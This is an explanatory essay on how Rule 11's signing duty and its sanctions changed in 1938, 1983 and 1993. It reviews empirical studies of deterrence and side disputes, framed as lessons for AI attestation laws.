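# What certification duties have achieved under Rule 11, and what AI attestation rules can learn

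## What does a signature under Rule 11 certify, and how have the penalties changed?

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the signing of papers in civil lawsuits in U.S. federal courts. The signer, usually a lawyer, certifies that the paper rests on a reasonable inquiry, meaning the checking that a competent person would do in the circumstances before signing. A judge can penalize a signer who skipped this inquiry with a sanction, such as a fine, an order to pay the opponent's legal fees or a reprimand.

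Rule 11 took effect in 1938. The Supreme Court, which makes the federal rules under a power Congress gave it, rewrote the penalties in 1983 and again in 1993 but kept the basic duty to sign. Lawyers have therefore filed the same kinds of document in the same courts under three different sets of penalties. Few legal duties to vouch for a document allow such a comparison. It is newly useful because legislators have begun to require companies that build or use AI systems to provide attestations, which are formal statements that something is true or that a rule has been followed.

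### What the signer vouches for

A civil suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out what the defendant did and why the law provides a remedy. The defendant files an answer. Either side may then file motions, which ask the judge for a ruling. Rule 11 covers all of these papers, but it excludes discovery, when the parties must give each other evidence, because discovery has its own certification rule. At least one lawyer must sign each paper in their own name, and a person without a lawyer must sign personally, but most papers don't require an oath.

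Under the current text in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Civil Procedure*, the signer certifies four things to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. First, the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay. Second, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. Third, its factual claims have evidence behind them or, if the signer labels them this way, will likely have it after further investigation. Fourth, its denials of the other side's factual claims have a basis in the evidence or, if the signer labels them this way, reasonably rest on belief or a lack of information.

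A signer certifies that there were grounds for a claim, not that the claim is correct. Risinger (1976) pointed out in *Honesty in Pleading and Its Enforcement* that one side's position in any real controversy is untrue, though both sides may hold theirs honestly. The Advisory Committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules and publishes notes explaining them, wrote in 1993 that a party can lose on a question of fact and still have had enough evidence to raise it.

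How much checking counts as reasonable depends on the case. The Committee's 1983 note, also in the U.S. Code, lists the time available, whether the signer had to rely on a client for the facts, whether the signer's view of the law was plausible, and whether the signer depended on another lawyer. The Committee also told judges to avoid hindsight. *Sanctions Under the New Federal Rule 11* (Schwarzer, 1985), an early guide by a federal trial judge in California, added that the signer need not do the checking personally but must end up with facts. A client's bare assurance that a driver was negligent, or that certain people conspired, is not enough, however firmly the lawyer believes it.

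### 1938: an honest belief was enough

Under the 1938 version of Rule 11, a lawyer's signature certified that the lawyer had read the pleading, that to the best of their knowledge, information and belief there was "good ground to support it", and that its purpose was not delay. A court could strike an offending pleading as "sham and false" and could discipline a lawyer for a wilful violation. The standard was subjective. It depended on what the signer knew or intended, so a lawyer who sincerely believed a careless allegation faced little risk of punishment.

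The drafters of the 1938 rules turned to lawyers' signatures because oaths had failed. According to Risinger, David Dudley Field, the principal author of New York's 1848 code of procedure, required every pleading to be sworn in the hope of making litigation more honest. But perjury in pleadings was very rarely prosecuted, because there were too many pleadings and perjury was too hard to prove. The client could blame the lawyer's jargon and the lawyer could point to the client's oath, so neither took responsibility for the contents. Professor Sunderland, one of the 1938 drafters, wrote that a lawyer's certificate seemed "at least worth trying" instead. Some federal courts had required lawyers to certify "good ground" since 1842, but Risinger could find no reported case by 1938 whose outcome had depended on that requirement, probably because there was no penalty for violating it.

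The new rule allowed penalties, but judges rarely imposed them. Risinger found 19 reported cases up to 1976 in which one side truly invoked Rule 11 against the other, the first in 1950. Judges found violations in nine of these, and in two other cases where they raised the rule themselves. Three of these eleven cases led to a penalty for a lawyer. One court made the lawyers pay the other side's expenses. Another disbarred a lawyer, but an appeals court reversed the order. The third had the lawyer's name indexed in case of further trouble. *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation* (Kritzer and Zemans, 1993) likewise reports sanctions in 3 of 19 reported cases with Rule 11 motions between 1938 and 1976, based on a count by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts.

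Reported cases are a poor sample of what happens in court, as Kritzer and Zemans themselves warn. Still, the Committee also concluded in 1983 that the rule had not deterred abuse in practice. It blamed judges' reluctance to punish and confusion about what conduct the rule required and which penalties were available. The subjective standard may have contributed to that reluctance. Risinger observed that under the older procedure for striking sham pleadings, judges disliked granting a motion that implied the lawyer was dishonest.

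### 1983: reasonable inquiry and compulsory sanctions

The 1983 amendment replaced "good ground" with a certificate that the paper was well grounded in fact and legally tenable after reasonable inquiry. It dropped the requirement of wilfulness and set an objective standard, based on what a reasonable signer would have done regardless of what the actual signer believed. Schwarzer said there was no room for "a pure heart, empty head defense". The amendment also extended the certificate to clients who sign papers and made sanctions mandatory, providing that a court that found a violation "shall impose" one.

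*Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises* (1991) shows how far the objective standard could reach. Business Guides published trade directories and planted small errors in them, called seeds, to catch copyists. In 1986 it asked a federal court for an emergency order against Chromatic, a one-man competitor, claiming that ten seeds had turned up in Chromatic's directory. The judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no error. An employee had compiled the list of seeds by a faulty method, and nobody had checked it. The trial court accepted that explanation but still dismissed the suit and ordered Business Guides to pay $13,865.66 for Chromatic's legal expenses and costs. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the result by five votes to four. Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority that signing a document signals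 to the court that it should be taken seriously, and that the client was often better placed than its lawyer to check the facts. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, called the liability "most troubling and chilling" and thought it wrong to punish a client who had a lawyer for a good-faith mistake about the facts.

Sanctions were compulsory, but judges still chose the penalty. A sanction depended on the quality of a particular filing, regardless of who won the case, and the rule was not meant as fee shifting, in which the losing side pays the winner's legal costs. But the only example of a sanction in the rule's text was payment of the opponent's expenses, including legal fees, so opponents had a financial reason to ask for sanctions.

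Withdrawing a complaint did not protect its signer from penalties. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx Corp.* (1990), a law firm had accused a clothing manufacturer of running exclusive retail arrangements in every major American city. The firm had only telephoned salespeople in four eastern cities, and it had made no inquiry about one of the brands. It withdrew the complaint within months, but more than three years later the trial court fined the firm $21,452.52 and its client $10,701.26. The justices held that the violation occurred when the complaint was filed and that withdrawing it did not undo the violation. They reasoned that litigants who could escape penalties by dropping a case would lose all incentive to investigate before filing.

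### 1993: optional sanctions and a chance to correct

A scholar quoted by the New York City Bar Association (2023) counted about 25 reported Rule 11 cases in the 45 years before the 1983 amendment and at least 6,000 in the ten years after it. The Committee then redesigned the penalties but kept the objective standard.

Judges now "may" impose a sanction, which must be no more than is needed to deter the signer and others in a similar position. Monetary sanctions are ordinarily penalties paid to the court. The opponent can receive legal fees only if it requests them in a motion, effective deterrence requires the award, and the fees resulted directly from the violation. A client with a lawyer no longer pays for the lawyer's frivolous legal arguments. The signer's law firm is normally held responsible along with the signer, which the Supreme Court had ruled out under the 1983 text.

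The largest procedural change was the safe harbor, which gives a signer 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged statement without penalty. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the signer, and can take it to the judge only if the signer does neither in that time. According to the Committee's note in the U.S. Code, parties under the 1983 rule had sometimes clung to doubtful claims for fear that dropping them would look like admitting a violation. The safe harbor does not apply when the judge starts the sanctions process. The judge must then order the signer to explain, and may take a correction into account.

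Two amendments changed what a signature certifies. A plaintiff may now allege facts that are "likely to have evidentiary support" after investigation, if the complaint identifies them, because the proof is sometimes in the defendant's files. In exchange, the duty now continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps arguing for a claim after learning that it has no merit certifies it again.

| | 1938 rule | 1983 rule | 1993 rule |
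|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of fault | Subjective: discipline only for wilful violations | Objective: reasonable inquiry | Objective: reasonable inquiry, with room for labelled facts that await evidence |
| Who can start proceedings | Text silent; courts accepted opponents' motions and sometimes acted alone | Opponent or judge | Opponent, after serving the motion and waiting 21 days; or judge |
| Is a sanction required? | No | Yes, once the judge finds a violation | No |
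| Who receives the money | Text provides for no payment | Opponent, if the judge awards expenses | Ordinarily the court; exceptionally the opponent |
| Is correction allowed? | No provision for withdrawing a false claim | Withdrawal does not erase the violation | Yes, within 21 days of the opponent's motion; no such right if the judge acts first |

### One careless complaint under three rules

Suppose a former warehouse worker tells a lawyer that his employer cheats staff of overtime pay at twelve sites. He has pay slips from one. The lawyer believes him and signs a complaint about all twelve without checking anything. An hour's search of a public register would have shown that an unrelated company owns eight of them. The employer spends $40,000 defending itself, $25,000 of it on the eight sites it never owned.

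Under the 1938 rule, the lawyer probably faces no penalty. She believed what she signed, so the violation was not wilful. The judge deals with the eight sites in the ordinary course of the case, and the employer bears its own costs. An unusually strict judge could still penalize her. In 1973 a federal court in Pennsylvania made lawyers pay all the expenses their violation had caused, and the Committee later cited that decision in support of the 1983 standard.

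Under the 1983 rule, she commits a violation as soon as she files. She had no pressing deadline and anyone could check the register, so her inquiry was unreasonable. If the employer complains or the judge notices, the judge must impose a sanction, and an order to pay the $25,000 is an obvious choice. Dropping the eight sites the next morning limits the damage but does not cancel the violation, so she may even decide it is safer to defend them.

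Under the 1993 rule, the employer serves its motion on her and must wait 21 days before filing it. If she withdraws the claims about the eight sites on the twentieth day, the employer can no longer file the motion, she pays nothing, and the employer bears its own costs. If she refuses to withdraw them, the judge may fine her and may award the employer some or all of the $25,000. If the judge raises the error first, she does not get the 21 days, but any fine goes to the court, and the judge can impose one only if the order to explain came before she dropped or settled the claims. Labelling the claims about the eight sites as likely to find support would not have protected her, because she would still have had a duty to investigate them.

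From 1983, Rule 11 penalized people mostly for signing a careless filing, but since 1993 it has penalized them mostly for refusing to withdraw one. The Supreme Court had warned against nearly this arrangement in *Cooter & Gell*. The Committee in effect accepted weaker pressure to check filings before signing in return for quicker withdrawals.

### Certification, audits and bans on false statements

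A certification duty of this kind requires the person who writes or presents a document to check it, while an audit gives that work to an outsider. The law clerk who telephoned the businesses in *Business Guides* did roughly what an auditor does, checking someone else's claims with no stake in the answer. The author usually knows far more than any outsider and can check with less effort, but also has more to gain from not checking. Judges who enforce Rule 11 may also see less than an auditor would, because signers need not reveal confidential communications with their clients to show that they made a proper inquiry.

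A general ban on false statements, such as the law of perjury, typically punishes people who lie knowingly and imposes no duty to investigate, so a person who never checked and sincerely believed a falsehood escapes punishment. The 1938 rule, with its test of wilfulness, was close to such a ban with a signature requirement added. Failure to check became punishable in its own right only in 1983. AI legislation draws on all three devices. A law that forbids only knowing falsehoods gives a company no reason to find out whether its statements are true.

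### What the penalties might do

In 1983, the Committee foresaw the three effects that the argument over Rule 11 has centered on ever since. It expected sanctions to deter groundless filings. It worried about satellite litigation, which is lawyers' term for side disputes over whether someone broke the rule, and told judges to decide such questions on the existing record as far as possible. It also said it did not intend to chill lawyers' enthusiasm or creativity. A chilling effect is the loss of legitimate claims because people fear being penalized by mistake.

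Schwarzer saw the same hazards and thought judges could manage them. He conceded that a lawyer who wants delay might welcome a side dispute, but he denied that lawyers lose anything legitimate when they give up tactics they cannot justify. His argument holds only if judges can reliably tell a weak claim from a groundless one.

Researchers can count the motions and rulings that side disputes produce, but deterrence and chilling both result in papers that are never filed. An outside observer can hardly tell a groundless complaint that a lawyer wisely dropped from a sound one that a lawyer was afraid to bring. There was also no baseline. Kritzer and Zemans remark that nobody had established, before the 1983 amendment, whether frivolous filings were common.

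## Did mandatory sanctions deter groundless filings?

Most federal judges who answered a survey in 1990 thought the mandatory sanctions introduced in 1983 had deterred some groundless filings, but few thought the effect was large. There is no count of groundless filings from before 1983, so the evidence consists of the size of the penalties, the judges' opinions, and a study of two courts in one city that enforced nearly the same rule with different severity.

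### When checking pays

A signer who cares only about money will check a paper when the check costs less than the penalty it can be expected to save. Let C be the cost of checking and S the size of the sanction. Let P be the chance of a sanction for a signer who skips the check, and Q the lower chance for a signer who makes it. Checking pays if

C < (P − Q) × S

Suppose an hour's search of a public register costs a lawyer $150 and the usual sanction is $2,500. She will search if doing so cuts her risk of being sanctioned from 10% to 1%, which saves her $225 on average, but she will file without searching if it cuts the risk only from 3% to 1%, which saves her an average of $50.

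A large sanction therefore achieves little if opponents rarely complain or judges rarely act, because P is then small. Each time a judge mistakenly penalizes someone who did check, Q rises and checking looks less worthwhile. Filers may also avoid checking because it takes time and can expose a fatal flaw in a claim that the other side would have paid to settle.

Economists have mostly studied the wider question of when a plaintiff will sue. In *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, Bebchuk and Chang (1996) argue that because plaintiffs cannot predict outcomes with certainty, they may bring frivolous suits when litigation is cheap relative to the amount at stake and hold back sound ones when it is expensive. A 5% chance of winning $1 million is worth $50,000, so a suit that costs $20,000 is worth bringing even though it will almost certainly fail. An 80% chance of winning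 $10,000 does not justify the same expense. Making the loser pay the winner's fees does not fully solve the problem, so Bebchuk and Chang analyze rules under which payment also depends on how decisively one side won. Rule 11 is a rough version of this, because it penalizes claims that had no reasonable basis and spares those that narrowly lose. In *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs*, Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993) study the related problem of how to set awards and penalties when some plaintiffs are much more likely to win than others.

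A sanction of a few thousand dollars would hardly deter the plaintiff with the $50,000 gamble. It is more likely to deter carelessness, because there it mainly has to exceed the cost of investigating before filing. *Modeling Frivolous Suits* (Bone, 1997) points out that most earlier models dealt with plaintiffs who know their suit is frivolous. Bone models plaintiffs who file without investigating and so don't know whether their suit has merit, and he thinks such cases make up much of what people call frivolous. The 1983 duty of reasonable inquiry was aimed at these cases.

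### How much did a careless signer risk?

For its *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991), the Federal Judicial Center searched the records of 55,328 civil cases in five federal districts, most of them filed between 1987 and mid-1990, and found 205 rulings that imposed sanctions, or one for every 270 cases. Most of these rulings ordered a payment to the opponent. The District of Columbia had the highest median payment, at $3,776, and Eastern Michigan the lowest, at $1,000. Multiplying the chance of a sanction by the median payment gives an expected penalty of about $4 to $14 for each case filed. A few awards were far larger, up to $50,000, but using average payments still gives only about $12.

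These figures are somewhat too low, because many of the cases were still open and judges could still impose sanctions. The Center used the ages of the cases to project how many would eventually involve a request for sanctions or an order by the judge. Its projections exceed the raw counts by roughly 25 to 40 percent, depending on the district. If sanctions rose by the same proportion, the expected penalty would be about $5 to $20 per case.

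But most cases contain nothing groundless, so a lawyer with a bad claim ran a higher risk of sanctions than the average filer. Nobody knows how much higher, because nobody knows how many cases were groundless. If one case in twenty contained a groundless paper, there were about 2,766 such cases, and judges imposed one sanction for every 13 or 14 of them.

Judges' own estimates imply a greater risk of sanctions. The Federal Judicial Center's *Rule 11*, the full report on the same research, says the median judge recalled six to ten cases with groundless papers in the past year and about two orders imposing sanctions. That suggests a risk of between one in five and one in three.

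| Basis of the estimate | Chance of a sanction | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Every case filed | 0.37% | $4 to $14 |
| Groundless cases, if they were 5% of all cases | 7.4% | $74 to $280 |
| Groundless cases, from judges' estimates | 20% to 33% | $200 to $1,260 |

The figures in the bottom row are probably too high, since judges could not count groundless papers they never noticed. They also apply only to a lawyer who knows the claim is groundless. A lawyer who hasn't checked must allow for the chance that the claim is sound. If one unchecked claim in five is groundless, the expected penalty for not checking falls to between $40 and $250, even on the judges' estimates. A penalty of that size might justify spending an hour checking a public register, but not a week interviewing people.

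Besides any monetary sanction, a lawyer accused of a violation had to spend time answering the accusation, and a public reprimand could damage a career. The Federal Judicial Center noticed that in civil rights cases, judges in three districts set sanctions below $1,000 more often when the parties had lawyers than when they did not. It suggested that judges might be counting on the harm to a lawyer's reputation to make up for the smaller sanction, but the numbers were too small to test this.

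The judges' estimates also show that a lawyer who broke the rule had a good chance of escaping sanctions, even though they were mandatory. The questionnaire defined groundless papers as those that did not meet the requirements of Rule 11, so every one that a judge found should have led to a sanction. Yet the typical judge recalled three to five times as many cases with groundless papers as sanctions. About 27% of judges had imposed no sanctions in the past year, though only 6% recalled no groundless papers. Many violations presumably drew no complaint, and the Federal Judicial Center suggested that judges who disliked imposing sanctions may have avoided finding violations.

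### What the judges thought

The Federal Judicial Center sent its questionnaire to all 751 active and senior federal trial judges, and 583 replied, 564 with completed forms. The questionnaire covered only cases in which both sides had lawyers. One summary in the Center's report dates the mailing to November 1989, but the questionnaire is dated November 1990 and includes a question about a call for comments issued that August.

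Among judges who gave an opinion, 41% said the problem of groundless litigation in their district had eased since 1983, 43% said it had stayed the same, and 8% said it had grown worse. The other 8% said there had never been a problem. More than half of those who saw an improvement called it slight. Almost a fifth of all respondents gave no opinion, often because they had become judges after 1983.

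Three-quarters of the judges said in 1990 that groundless litigation was a small problem or no problem, and only 4% called it a large one. The problem may always have been small, leaving the rule little to deter, or the rule may have reduced it.

The judges also rated how well Rule 11 deterred seven kinds of groundless filing. For each kind, 58% to 71% called it slightly or moderately effective. They rated it highest against unfounded factual claims in complaints, where 53% called it moderately or very effective and 10% called it ineffective. For unfounded denials in defendants' answers, only 29% called it moderately or very effective, and another 29% called it ineffective.

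The deterrence condition would predict that difference. Complaints were the main target in between 34% and 54% of the sanctions proceedings in the five districts, while answers were the main target in only 4% or 5%. A defendant's lawyer who denied everything without checking therefore had little to fear. The pattern is some evidence that the risk of a sanction affected behavior, although judges may just have given higher ratings where they had seen the rule in use.

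### Rule 11 against the judges' other tools

The Federal Judicial Center asked judges how well various tools worked for managing groundless litigation in their own courts. The judges rated Rule 11 well below the best-rated tools, which were prompt rulings on motions to dismiss and motions for summary judgment. In a motion to dismiss, the defendant typically argues that the law provides no remedy even if the plaintiff's facts are true. In a motion for summary judgment, a party argues that the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to decide.

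| Tool | Not effective | Slightly | Moderately | Very |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rulings on motions to dismiss | 9% | 12% | 27% | 51% |
| Prompt rulings on summary judgment | 8% | 13% | 28% | 51% |
| Conferences with the lawyers to narrow the issues | 6% | 19% | 36% | 40% |
| Informal warnings | 5% | 25% | 40% | 31% |
| Rule 11 sanctions | 7% | 33% | 37% | 23% |
| Sanctions for misconduct in discovery | 4% | 25% | 50% | 22% |
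| Charging lawyers for needlessly prolonging a case | 17% | 39% | 26% | 18% |
| Making losing plaintiffs pay the defendant's fees | 27% | 36% | 25% | 12% |

Unlike a sanction, a prompt ruling ends a bad claim without any inquiry into what the signer did before filing, so the claim can no longer be used to extract a settlement. In the economists' terms, the ruling reduces the gain from a groundless suit, while a sanction adds to the cost. The Center also suggested that judges rated Rule 11 lower because they had fewer occasions to use it.

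Some of the improvement that 41% of judges had noticed since 1983 may be due to other changes. The amendments of August 1983 also expanded judges' powers to hold conferences and narrow the issues before trial, and in 1986 the Supreme Court made summary judgment easier to obtain. Judges rated both tools above Rule 11, and the survey does not separate their effects from the rule's.

### One city, two courts

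Hess (1992), in *Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court*, came closest to finding a control group. Washington State had adopted nearly the same rule in 1985, and Spokane had both a federal and a state trial court. The federal judges enforced the rule more strictly, granting 9 of 31 requests for sanctions (29%) in 1990, while the state judges granted 4 of 48 (8%). Hess suggested that state judges may have hesitated because they usually saw a case for the first time when they ruled on a motion. Some lawyers thought it was because state judges had to win elections.

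If stricter enforcement deters, lawyers in the federal court should have checked more and filed fewer frivolous papers. Among lawyers who practiced mainly in federal court, 71% said the rule had made them investigate facts more, compared with 49% of those mainly in state court. But only 38% of the federal group thought the rule had reduced frivolous filings, compared with 49% of the state group. Three of the six federal judges saw a reduction, as did seven of the nine state judges who replied. Hess concluded that the data did not appear to support the idea that tougher enforcement would bring greater benefits.

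Lawyers can do more checking without frivolous filings falling any further. A lawyer may investigate a weak claim thoroughly and file it anyway, or spend the extra hours on claims that were sound from the start. Hess warned against treating additional inquiry as a benefit in itself.

But the comparison is a weak test. The federal group had only 41 lawyers, and a gap of 11 percentage points between groups of this size could easily arise by chance. The gap in checking is less likely to be due to chance. Many of the lawyers also worked in both courts to some extent and may have carried habits from one to the other. State practice may also have been sloppier to begin with, leaving more room for improvement.

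The federal lawyers in the study were also describing the effects of a rule that had been strictly enforced for only about a year. In 1990 federal judges imposed about 13 times as many sanctions per case filed as the state court did. But from 1984 to 1989 they had imposed only ten in some 5,700 cases, less than twice the state court's 1990 rate. The study doesn't support those who wanted more sanctions, but it can't rule out that years of strict enforcement would have worked.

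Hess's findings also cast some doubt on the national survey. In both courts, judges were more likely than lawyers to say that the rule had reduced frivolous filings. Most judges also believed it had reduced papers filed to delay or harass, while most lawyers saw no effect. Judges see more cases than any one lawyer does, but they don't see lawyers decide whether to file. A survey that asks only judges may therefore make the rule look more effective than it was.

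### Few sanctions or few violations?

Defenders of the rule can reply that the number of sanctions doesn't measure deterrence, because an effective threat leaves judges few violations to punish. The 205 sanctions could have come from 4,100 groundless cases, of which judges punished one in twenty, or from 410, of which they punished half. If there were only 410, the expected penalty for each groundless case would be ten times as high, and lawyers would have good reason to be careful.

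Several judges described the rule this way, including one who told the Federal Judicial Center, "I think the existence of Rule 11, not its use, has helped." Two-thirds of judges had warned lawyers in at least a few cases in the past year that a particular filing might lead to sanctions. The federal judges in Spokane told Hess that such warnings had worked in 59 of 64 instances. This is plausible, because a warning sharply raises the risk of sanctions for a paper while its signer can still withdraw or correct it, but the judges were assessing their own warnings.

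The reply also has a weakness, because a rule that deterred nobody would produce just as few sanctions if groundless filings had always been rare. Trends over time might help separate the two possibilities, since violations should decline as lawyers learn to comply if the rule works. Some judges did report such a decline, but 18% said they now imposed sanctions more often than before and only 10% said less often. Part of the increase may reflect firmer support from the appeals courts. In the federal court in Spokane, requests for sanctions fell from 16 in 1985 to 11 in 1987, consistent with deterrence, but then climbed to 31 in 1990. Lawyers might have become more careless, or readier to accuse one another.

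## How many side disputes did mandatory sanctions create?

In five federal districts in the late 1980s, about two or three of every hundred civil cases led to a side dispute over Rule 11. Most of these disputes were brief and ended without a sanction. They took a modest amount of judges' time, but the study that counted them did not measure what they cost the parties.

### A count from court files

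The count comes from *Rule 11 Final Report to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*, the Federal Judicial Center study by Wiggins and Willging that also supplied the sanction amounts used to estimate deterrence. They searched the electronic dockets (running lists of everything filed in each case) of the federal trial courts in Arizona, the District of Columbia, Northern Georgia, Eastern Michigan and Western Texas. Of the 55,328 civil cases, 980 contained a motion for sanctions or an order in which the judge raised the question. The researchers then examined those case files.

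Wiggins and Willging adjusted the raw share of 1.8% for cases that were still open by using a life table, which actuaries use to estimate lifespans when many of the people studied are still alive. The table estimates the risk at each age from the cases that have reached that age.

Suppose a court has 1,000 cases, of which 600 are three years old and 400 are one year old. In their first year, 1% of each group drew a motion, which makes ten. Six more of the older cases drew one over the next two years, bringing the total to 16 in 1,000, or 1.6%. But those six came from only the 594 older cases that had not already drawn a motion, so the risk in those two years was about 1%. A new case therefore has about a 2% chance of drawing a motion within three years.

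Wiggins and Willging used this method to estimate that 2.0% of cases in the District of Columbia and Northern Georgia, and 3.1% in Western Texas, would involve Rule 11 within a little over three years of filing. Their estimate for Eastern Michigan, 2.4%, covers only the first 22 months because that court adopted electronic dockets later. Its eventual rate was probably higher.

The researchers chose the five courts mainly because their dockets were searchable, not at random. The search relied on docket sheet entries, so it may have missed some requests made within other motions, and it could not detect threats that lawyers made by letter or telephone.

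### Why published opinions mislead

Much of the alarm about side disputes rested on counts of published opinions, such as the figure of at least 6,000 reported cases in ten years that the New York City Bar Association quoted. The Federal Judicial Center counted far fewer, with 835 trial court opinions and 346 appellate opinions from 1984 through 1989. Part of the difference is the shorter period. But the Center also excluded opinions that mentioned Rule 11 only in passing or by analogy, which were more than half of the trial court opinions its search found.

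Published opinions also leave out most disputes. From 1983 through 1989, judges in the five districts published 66 opinions on Rule 11, but the case files contain 769 rulings from a shorter period. Judges imposed sanctions more often in published opinions, in response to 43% of motions nationwide, compared with 27% of the motions they ruled on in the five districts.

A reader of published opinions would therefore have underestimated the number of disputes and overestimated the chance of a sanction. The opinions also came disproportionately from a few courts. The federal trial courts in Manhattan and Chicago produced 38% of the published trial court opinions, and ten judges wrote a fifth of them. These two courts may simply have published more of their rulings, but they may also have had more disputes than the five courts the researchers studied.

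### What happened to a motion

The 980 cases produced 1,264 motions or orders that opened a sanctions dispute. Litigants filed about 95% of them, and judges started the rest.

| | Arizona | District of Columbia | Northern Georgia | Eastern Michigan | Western Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of cases with Rule 11 activity | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Drew written opposition | 69% | 74% | 68% | 72% | 65% |
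| Went to a hearing | 40% | 10% | 13% | 48% | 12% |
| Ended without a ruling | 27% | 36% | 15% | 32% | 24% |
| Rulings that imposed a sanction | 26% | 20% | 25% | 31% | 29% |
| Sanctions that paid the opponent | 80% | 86% | 90% | 93% | 70% |

The accused side usually answered in writing. Hearings were less common, and most involved only argument by the lawyers. Of 250 hearings, 18 included evidence, and 12 of those were in Western Texas.

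Between 15% and 36% of the motions and orders never received a ruling, even though the judge had resolved the underlying issue or the case had ended. The Federal Judicial Center suggested that judges put off ruling on sanctions until they had decided the main issue, and that this decision often settled both. It also suspected that some requests were boilerplate lawyers had added to other motions, and that judges saw no need to respond to them.

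The judges imposed 205 sanctions in 769 rulings. Fewer than one in five requests led to a sanction if those that ended without a ruling are included. The judges explained many of the rulings in written opinions, but these devoted an average of only one to two and a half pages to Rule 11. Together, the opinions came to 827 pages, from five courts over two to three and a half years.

Some disputes continued after the ruling. The losing side asked judges to reconsider 55 rulings, and the judges reversed themselves three times. Litigants appealed 85 rulings, or about one in nine. Few federal judges would consider that many, but each appeal required another round of briefs about a lawyer's conduct, often in addition to the dispute between the clients.

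The burden was lighter partly because the procedure was brief. In 34 of the 67 proceedings that judges opened themselves, they issued no order telling the target to explain the filing, which presumably left the target with no written notice or chance to respond. Nineteen of the 34 involved prisoners or other people without a lawyer. A full hearing for every accused signer would have been fairer, but it would have multiplied the work.

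### A reward for complaining

Of the 205 sanctions, 169 were payments to the opponent and only 18 were fines payable to the court. In many courts, opponents could seek this money with little extra work by adding a request for sanctions to a motion they were already filing.

In the Arizona case files, about 15% of the requests that judges had disposed of, with or without a ruling, led to a payment to the party that made them, and the average payment was $5,618. A request was therefore worth roughly $840 on average. The figure was about $900 in Northern Georgia, $620 in the District of Columbia and between $370 and $380 in the other two districts. These amounts would easily cover an extra paragraph in a motion to dismiss, but a lawyer would seldom have had reason to research and file a separate motion unless the case for sanctions seemed unusually strong or the lawyer wanted something besides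 money.

Willging (1988), in *The Rule 11 Sanctioning Process*, examined the incentive from the lawyers' side. He interviewed 36 judges and 60 lawyers from six courts that imposed sanctions often and two that did so rarely, and analyzed a quarter of the published opinions that mainly concerned Rule 11. More than two-thirds of the judges in the sanctions cases he studied said their main purpose was deterrence, which calls for the mildest penalty that will work. Others wanted to compensate the opponent, so they based the sanction on the opponent's legal fees.

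Willging concluded that side disputes arose mainly from large compensatory awards, and far less often from modest fines and reprimands. When a sanction depends on the opponent's fees, it grows the longer a bad claim survives, which gives both sides more reason to fight over it. He therefore recommended that judges intervene before the fees accumulate.

The evidence that larger awards prolong the dispute is mixed. Large awards tend to come from large cases, where the parties have more money and perhaps more reason to fight about everything. In the published opinions that Wiggins and Willging later reviewed, the size of the award did not appear to affect how likely an appeal was, though they thought the point needed more data. There is better evidence that parties had an incentive to make accusations.

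Besides seeking money, lawyers used Rule 11 for leverage or to intimidate the other side, several judges told the researchers. One complained of lawyers "filing motions for sanctions against opposing counsel who first sought sanctions". Another wanted anyone who lost a sanctions motion to pay the other side's costs automatically.

### Groundless accusations and angrier lawyers

Many judges thought that requests for sanctions were themselves often groundless. Of the 534 who gave an opinion, 5% said that none of the requests they had seen were groundless, 55% said a few or some, 9% said half, and 31% said many or most. The summary in the survey's final report says that 38% of judges thought half or more were groundless, while the Federal Judicial Center's shorter account of the survey gives the 31% who answered "many" or "most".

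A request for sanctions can fail and still have had a reasonable basis, so the low success rate does not prove the judges right. But a groundless request is itself a paper signed under Rule 11, so if the judges' answers are accurate, the rule was producing a good number of the careless filings it was meant to prevent.

Half of the judges who gave an opinion said that requests for sanctions usually worsened needless conflict between opposing lawyers, and only 8% said that they usually reduced it. Some judges doubted that the requests were to blame, and one wrote that Rule 11 motions were more often the effect of a hostile relationship than its cause.

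Requests for sanctions could also create conflicts of interest between lawyers and their clients, since each might try to blame the other for a bad filing. About two-thirds of the judges who answered had seen this happen, but most of them said it happened in only a few cases. More than a third of the judges could not say, presumably because they seldom see lawyers' discussions with their clients.

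In the Federal Judicial Center's corrected survey results, 69% of judges thought requests for sanctions had no effect on settlement or had effects that canceled out, 20% thought they impeded settlement more often than not, and 11% thought they usually encouraged it. The Center's summary originally gave the 20% figure as 50%, which was widely distributed before an erratum corrected it. The printed table had repeated the percentages from the question about conflict between lawyers. Willging's interviews suggest that the size of the penalty matters, because modest sanctions tended to help cases settle. Judges and lawyers also warned him that the threat of a sanction could coerce a party into settling.

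### Would another judge have ruled the same way?

Unpredictable penalties encourage disputes because an accuser can hope for a severe judge and the accused for a lenient one. In Arizona, one judge imposed sanctions in 0% of rulings, another in 11% and a third in 57%. Differences between judges were also statistically significant in Northern Georgia and Eastern Michigan, but not in the District of Columbia or Western Texas.

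The judges were ruling on different motions, so these differences do not prove that they applied different standards. Lawyers may have sought sanctions only from judges they thought receptive. A judge who dismissed bad claims early may also have removed the reason for filing a sanctions motion.

Kassin (1985), in *An Empirical Study of Rule 11 Sanctions*, avoided this problem with an experiment that gave different judges the same case. He prepared ten summaries based on published opinions, each ending with a party's request for summary judgment and sanctions. Each of the 292 federal trial judges who took part read one summary and said whether the other side had violated Rule 11 and whether it should pay the legal fees.

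Judges who had read the same summary often disagreed about whether there was a violation. Overall, 48% would have awarded expenses. Many judges still considered whether the lawyer had acted wilfully or in bad faith, even though the standard was objective. Judges who saw sanctions as compensation were the most likely to award fees, which fits what Willging heard in interviews three years later.

Kassin also asked the judges how often they had imposed sanctions in their own courts. Judges who had done so frequently were significantly tougher on the hypothetical cases than judges who had rarely or never done so. Differences in caseload therefore cannot fully explain why some judges punished more than others. The judges' region and length of service did not explain it either.

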